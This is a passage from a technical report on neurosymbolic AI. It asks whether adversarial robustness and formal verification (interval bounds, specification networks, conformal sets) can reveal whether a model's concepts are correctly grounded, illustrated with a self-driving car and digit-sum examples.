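| Square root of the sum of squared changes (L2 norm) | more reliance on spurious features |
| Largest change to any pixel (L∞ norm) | more reliance only if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the real one |

Under the first two limits, the attacker has one budget for the whole image. If a model recognises pedestrians by both their shape and the pavement behind them, the attacker has to split the budget between the two. Under the third limit, which Richards and colleagues used, every pixel has its own budget, so changing the pavement doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the pedestrian. The pavement then helps the model resist the attack only if its signal is strong enough to survive the change.

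The drawback is that the model fails more often where the spurious feature is missing, such as when a pedestrian crosses a road without a pavement. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* acknowledges this trade-off but reports counterexamples at smaller perturbation limits. The trade-off therefore exists under some conditions but can't be assumed for every model and every perturbation limit.

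A good robustness score therefore doesn't prove that a neurosymbolic model's concepts are well grounded. Adversarial training could even improve the score while the concepts come to depend more on the background. Both papers study classifiers without a symbolic program, so how far this applies to reasoning shortcuts is an open question.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same neurosymbolic model with and without a shortcut and then attacks both. The experiment below, proposed for this report, would do so. It needs a task that allows shortcuts and has known concepts, such as the rendered driving scenes. The models would share the same architecture, program and training images, and differ only in the concept labels they receive.

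| Group | Concept labels in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | shows which groundings the network finds by itself |
| B | correct | gives a well-grounded model |
| C | pedestrian and red light swapped | gives a wrong grounding that keeps all the information |
| D | both hazards labelled "red light" | gives a wrong grounding that merges concepts |

Group C is needed alongside A and B because concept labels give the network more information about the image, which could make it more robust whether or not the names are right. C receives as much information as B, but with the wrong names. If B and C were equally robust and A were weaker, the cause would be the extra supervision, not the grounding. If D were weaker than both B and C, the likely cause would be merging concepts.

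The result would also show which measure of shortcuts could serve as a security warning. If merging concepts makes a model easier to attack but swapping them doesn't, concept collapse would predict robustness better than concept accuracy, because collapse is high only for D.

A smaller version of the experiment would be easy to run. In van Krieken and colleagues' task with two binary digits, 11 of 20 otherwise identical training runs learned to swap the digits. Attacking all 20 models would show whether the ones that swap digits are easier to attack, and the proof suggests they shouldn't be. But the task has no shortcut that merges concepts, so it can't replace the larger experiment.

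Every model needs scores for both grounding and robustness. The grounding scores would be concept accuracy, a confusion matrix and collapse on ordinary images. The robustness scores would be label and concept accuracy, measured before the attack and under attack at several perturbation limits.

The attacks must also be adaptive, meaning designed around the model's structure. A standard gradient attack can fail because the program masks the useful gradients. The tester should therefore attack the concept outputs as well as the label, use exact inference or a large k when calculating gradients, and start each attack from several random points. The tester should also try attacks that don't use gradients, and increase the number of steps until more steps no longer help. An attack that fails even with a very large perturbation limit is too weak to measure robustness.

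The number of training runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the attack success rate has a standard deviation of 0.13 between runs, the largest that Richards and colleagues reported in their reduced-data experiments. About five runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one on Pathfinder. Detecting a gap of 0.05 would take more than 100 runs per group, or about 17 if the standard deviation were also 0.05 (own calculation).

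## How could these measures support formal verification?

Proofs about neurosymbolic models usually assume that the models' concepts correspond to their names, and measures of grounding could test that assumption. Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a specified set, whereas testing checks a finite number of inputs. If a gradient attack fails to change an image's label, another attack might still succeed, but a proof can show that no perturbation within a given limit changes the label.

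Attacks and proofs together give a range for a model's robustness. If an attack changes the model's label for 20 of 100 images and a verifier proves that 70 others are robust, the remaining 10 are undecided, so between 70% and 80% of the images are robust.

### From pixel ranges to label ranges

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) verifies models that add up the probabilities of concept vectors, as DeepProbLog does. The method and figures below are from the paper's first version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*.

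The verifier starts with a range for each pixel instead of a single value. It then works through the network layer by layer and calculates a range for each neuron, a technique called interval bound propagation. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, its output lies between 0.2 and 0.7. At the end of the network, the verifier has a range for the probability of each concept.

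The next step takes these ranges through the symbolic program. A compiler first turns the rules into a circuit that contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications. For the car, let r and p again be the probabilities of "red light" and "pedestrian". The circuit could compute

probability of "stop" = r + (1 − r) × p

As our own example, suppose r ranges from 0.7 to 0.95 and p from 0.1 to 0.3. Then (1 − r) × p ranges from 0.005 to 0.09, and adding r gives a range from 0.705 to 1.04, which we can cap at 1. The lower bound is above 0.5, so no perturbation within the limit can make the car drive on. With more than two labels, the lower bound for the correct label must exceed the upper bound for every other label.

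These bounds are safe but not exact. The formula's true minimum is 0.73, at r = 0.7 and p = 0.1. The verifier gets 0.705 because r occurs twice in the formula, and the interval method uses 0.7 for one occurrence and 0.95 for the other. The verifier can therefore fail to certify a robust image, but it never certifies one that isn't robust.

Exact bounds are much harder to compute. The circuit's output is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur where every probability is at one end of its range. With n network outputs, there are 2^n combinations of these endpoints to check in the worst case. A sum of five digits has 50 outputs, which gives about 10^15 combinations (own calculation).

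In the published version, Manginas and colleagues prove that a decision version of this problem is NP^PP-complete. One PP problem is deciding whether more than half of all possible assignments make a formula true. NP^PP contains problems whose proposed solutions can be checked by solving PP problems. Here, a proposed solution is a combination of range ends, and checking it means adding up the probabilities of the concept vectors. Compiling the rules in advance makes each check fast but doesn't remove the search for the right combination.

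The group therefore settles for approximate bounds. They combine the network and the circuit into one computation and pass it to auto_LiRPA, an existing neural network verifier.

### Certified rates on digits and dashcam images

In the digit experiments, the network, trained on labelled images, read single digits with 98% accuracy, and the program added them up. The table shows the share of sums that the verifier certified when each pixel could change by up to 0.001. The solver method still uses intervals for the network but computes exact bounds for the program. The last column assumes that 95.2% of single digits pass and that a sum passes only if all its digits do (own calculation).

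| Digits in the sum | Intervals only | Solver for the program | If each digit must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 78.1% |

The approximation lowered the rates by less than two percentage points. The rates fell mainly because longer sums contain more images, each of which can fail. This makes sense for addition, because misreading one digit always changes the sum.

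The solver soon became too slow. With a perturbation limit of 0.01, it didn't finish any sums of five or six digits in 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, averaged 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone. Manginas and colleagues report that their method was several orders of magnitude faster.

They also tested dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels from the ROAD-R dataset. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose between braking and accelerating. The property to verify was that the car brakes if there is a red light or a car in front, and always does exactly one of the two actions. An image passed if the probability of obeying these rules stayed above 0.5. The middle column assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 and converts the limit into the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file (own calculation).

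| Limit per pixel | In brightness steps | Certified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0% |

Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image, which is fast enough for large test sets. But the certified rate reached zero when the limit on changes to the image was still too small for an ordinary image file to store. Richards and colleagues allowed attacks 30 times larger than that on their digit images. A rate of 0% doesn't mean an attack would succeed on every image, because the bounds are loose. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounds and certified training, which trains a network to be easier to verify.

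### A certificate for the wrong concepts

A model with a reasoning shortcut can also receive a certificate of label robustness. The networks in these experiments had learned from concept labels, so shortcuts were not a concern. But the calculation needs only the network, the rules and the correct label, so it would run the same way on a model trained without concept labels.

For an image with only a red light, we use the ranges from the example above. We assume that the swapped car has the same ranges with the names exchanged, and that the merged car labels any hazard as a red light, with the exact range that "stop" has in the correct car (own calculation).

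| Car | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | Verifier's range for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70–0.95 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.705–1 |
| Swapped | 0.10–0.30 | 0.70–0.95 | 0.59–1 |
| Merged | 0.73–0.965 | 0 | 0.73–0.965 |

All three cars pass with the same exact range, 0.73 to 0.965, as expected from the earlier proof that such relabellings don't change label robustness. The swapped car has a worse lower bound only because the circuit uses "red light" twice. The merged car has the tightest bounds because only one of its outputs varies, so a developer who took tight bounds as a sign of a good model would choose it.

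The driving property in the dashcam experiment leaves even more room for error. The circuit computes

probability of obeying the rules = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

The certificate alone wouldn't reveal two kinds of fault. A car that always brakes scores 1 on every image, whatever the detector reports. A car that accelerates at a red light its detector has missed also scores 1. Neither fault explains the published results, because both networks were more than 96% accurate on their test images.

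### Properties stated through learned concepts

Engineers often want to prove something about stop signs or pedestrians, not about pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make this possible with specification networks, which are neural networks that stand in for concepts inside a logical formula. To verify that a driving network f slows down at stop signs, they would train a second network g to recognise stop signs and then prove

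if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x

They call their formal language for such properties NESAL. They used a prototype built on Marabou to verify properties of networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits. When a property failed, the prototype could return an input that violated it.

Such a proof concerns whatever g recognises, so its practical value depends on how well g is grounded. Suppose g misses 2% of the stop signs that a car encounters. If the proof covers all images, the car fails to slow down for at most 2% of those signs (own calculation). If the miss rate is unknown, the proof gives no assurance about real stop signs. False alarms are less dangerous, but if g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the verifier may report a violation where the car was right to keep driving.

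If g is the neurosymbolic model's own concept extractor, the network that recognises pedestrians, then the fixed program alone guarantees a property such as "if the pedestrian concept is active, the label is 'stop'". The proof would therefore succeed even for a network with random weights.

A separately trained specification network g makes a more useful check possible (own argument). The engineer could try to prove that the extractor reports a pedestrian whenever g does. The swapped car would fail this check, and the verifier could return an image where g reports a pedestrian and the extractor does not. This check tests the grounding itself, measured against g.

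Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from the network being verified, preferably with a different architecture too, to avoid systematic errors. This isn't enough for reasoning shortcuts, because a different dataset with the same rules can allow the same shortcuts. If two networks each had an independent 0.55 probability of learning swapped digits, as in van Krieken and colleagues' task, both would be swapped in 30% of cases and both correct in 20%. When a proof showed that they agree, they would therefore share the wrong grounding 60% of the time (own calculation). To avoid this, g needs to learn from concept labels.

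### An assurance argument in three claims

An assurance argument links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For a neurosymbolic model, the methods covered so far could support an argument with three claims (own synthesis):

- Uniqueness: the rules and the training data admit only the intended mapping.
- Grounding: someone has compared the trained model's concepts with true concepts, and the error rate is low.
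- Stability: the concepts stay the same under every perturbation within a stated limit.

| Measure | Claim | What it contributes | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut count of zero | Uniqueness | a perfect fit to the training data requires the right concepts | that the trained network fits perfectly |
| Concept accuracy, confusion matrix | Grounding | an error rate, and which concepts the model mixes up | anything about other kinds of images |
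| Concept collapse | Grounding | a warning of merged concepts | that no concepts are swapped |
| Concept entropy, disagreement | Grounding | a guide to which images to label | that a confident prediction is right |
| Attribution, locality tests | Grounding | evidence that a concept responds to the right region | that the concept has the right name |
| Interval bounds on concepts | Stability | a proof for each certified image | that the concept was right to begin with |

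A developer can prove uniqueness with the exhaustive search in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* if the search also covers mappings that merge concepts. The car would fail this test because its rules allow 26 shortcuts. Its developer would have to add concept labels or a second task, or drop the claim of uniqueness and rely on measured grounding.

Checking stability requires no new tool, because the interval method already calculates a range for each concept before it reaches the program. In the example above, "red light" stays above 0.5 and "pedestrian" stays below it, so the car's concepts are stable on that image. The swapped car's concepts are equally stable, so the claim about stability must be paired with the claim about grounding.

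Grounding and stability can be combined. Suppose that the concepts are correct for at least 99% of images and that the verifier certifies them as stable for 95%. Even if no image fails both ways, at least 94% of images have correct concepts that no perturbation within the limit can change (own calculation). If the rules are also right, these images get correct labels that follow from correct concepts.

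Uniqueness is then superfluous for the images and the model that were tested, but it is useful when the developer retrains the network. If the rules and the combinations of concepts stay the same, uniqueness still holds, but the developer has to collect the evidence for grounding and stability again.

### What 300 labelled examples can prove

The evidence for grounding comes from a sample, but statistics can still give a guarantee. Suppose a developer draws 300 images at random, compares the concepts with true labels and finds no error. If the true error rate were e, the probability of this result would be

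(1 − e)^300

If the error rate is 1%, the probability of finding no errors in 300 examples is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. Higher rates make an error-free sample even less likely, so a developer who finds no errors can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n examples gives an upper bound of 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% would take about 470 examples with only that one error (own calculation).

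This bound applies only to images from the same distribution as the sample. If a pedestrian and a red light appear together in 0.5% of images, the sample has a 22% chance of not containing this combination. A developer who wants a bound of 1% for each of the four traffic situations needs 300 images of each. The bound also doesn't cover attacks, since an attacker doesn't draw images at random.

The examples must also be independent. Manginas and colleagues took one frame every two seconds from the dashcam videos, so 300 consecutive frames show ten minutes of one drive, probably with many of the same cars and traffic lights. The calculation is also invalid if the developer finds errors, retrains the model and tests it on the same 300 images until it passes.

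Sampling can also help with robustness. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) checks the robustness of each input in a random sample and derives a probabilistic guarantee for the whole model. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, which matters for images with many thousands of pixels. A developer could take a similar approach to concepts by counting an image as a success only if its concepts are both correct and certified as stable. A run of 300 successes would then put an upper bound of about 1% on the share of images that fail either test (own argument).

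### How recent proposals treat grounding

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) proposes programming languages in which developers write a neurosymbolic program and its safety proof together. The proof first shows that the network has some property, then translates this property from the network's numbers into the terms of the real problem, and finally derives that the whole program is safe.

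Grounding belongs in the translation step. In Komendantskaya's example, one car follows another, and the following car's network receives the distance between them and their relative speed. The translation is then simple arithmetic that converts these values into numbers between −1 and 1. If the network received camera images instead, the translation would need a formula that links "a pedestrian on the road" to pixels. The paper offers no measure for this case. A measured error rate could serve here as an explicit assumption, but the conclusion would then hold only with a certain probability (own argument).

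*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) rates systems on reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Interfacing covers how well people and the system can exchange information, and its ratings range from a network's hidden features to symbols with a precise meaning. The ratings are qualitative, and the paper says formal definitions and concrete metrics are still needed. A rating based on the type of representation could not expose the Pathfinder shortcut, and neither could the interpretability ranking of Richards and colleagues.

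In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for systems such as self-driving cars and drones, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the proposal that deals most directly with grounding. They warn that if the perception part leaves out a pedestrian, the later reasoning can be formally correct about a wrong model of the world. They want each symbol to carry evidence of how the system grounded it, how uncertain it is and under which conditions it is valid. They still consider testing necessary where nobody can prove the grounding. They also advise against merging proofs, statistics and field observations into a single confidence score, because these differ in strength and rest on different assumptions.

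One kind of evidence they mention is a conformal bound. Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration data to produce a set of possible concept vectors for each new image. This set contains the true vector with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration data. An engineer could then verify that the car behaves safely for every vector in the set.

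Conformal sets would also expose the swapped car (own argument). If the four traffic situations are equally frequent, this car gives the true concept vector a probability of zero on half the images. To contain the truth 95% of the time, the sets would have to include even vectors with zero probability, which means all four vectors on every image. Such sets provide no information, which the developer would notice immediately. But the 95% guarantee is an average over all images, so the sets could still miss the truth on most images of a rare combination. Zheng and colleagues point to recent work on bounds that depend on the state of the system, which might reduce this problem.

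### Can anyone specify what a concept means?

A basic objection to verifying grounding is that nobody can write down what a concept means. Xie and colleagues, citing Seshia and Sadigh (2016), consider it extremely hard, if not impossible, to define a stop sign in terms of pixels, because the definition would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour. They add that such a definition would make machine learning unnecessary, since a programmer could turn it directly into a detector.

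Xie and colleagues propose replacing the definition with a specification network. This moves the problem to another network, where it may be easier to manage. A network that recognises only stop signs can be small and specialised, and many developers can test and share it. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide reference networks. However, an error in a shared reference would affect every system verified against it.

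Another answer is to leave the meaning undefined and make the proof conditional. An engineer proves what the car does if its concepts are correct, and separately measures how often they are correct. The three-claim argument works this way. The objection still applies, because the evidence for grounding is statistical and people have to decide what counts as a pedestrian when they label the images.

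Engineers can also specify part of a concept's meaning. For example, they could turn the locality test into a formal property that requires the "pedestrian" output to stay active however the pixels outside a box around the pedestrian change. A verifier could check this in principle (own argument), but current bounds are far too loose. The verifier would have to cover every possible value of those pixels, while the certified rate on dashcam images fell to zero at a change of 0.001.

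The objection is weakest for artificial images. In Pathfinder, a drawing program places the dots and lines, so "dot at this position" has an exact definition. An engineer could state correct grounding as a formal property for these images and check it on each drawing.
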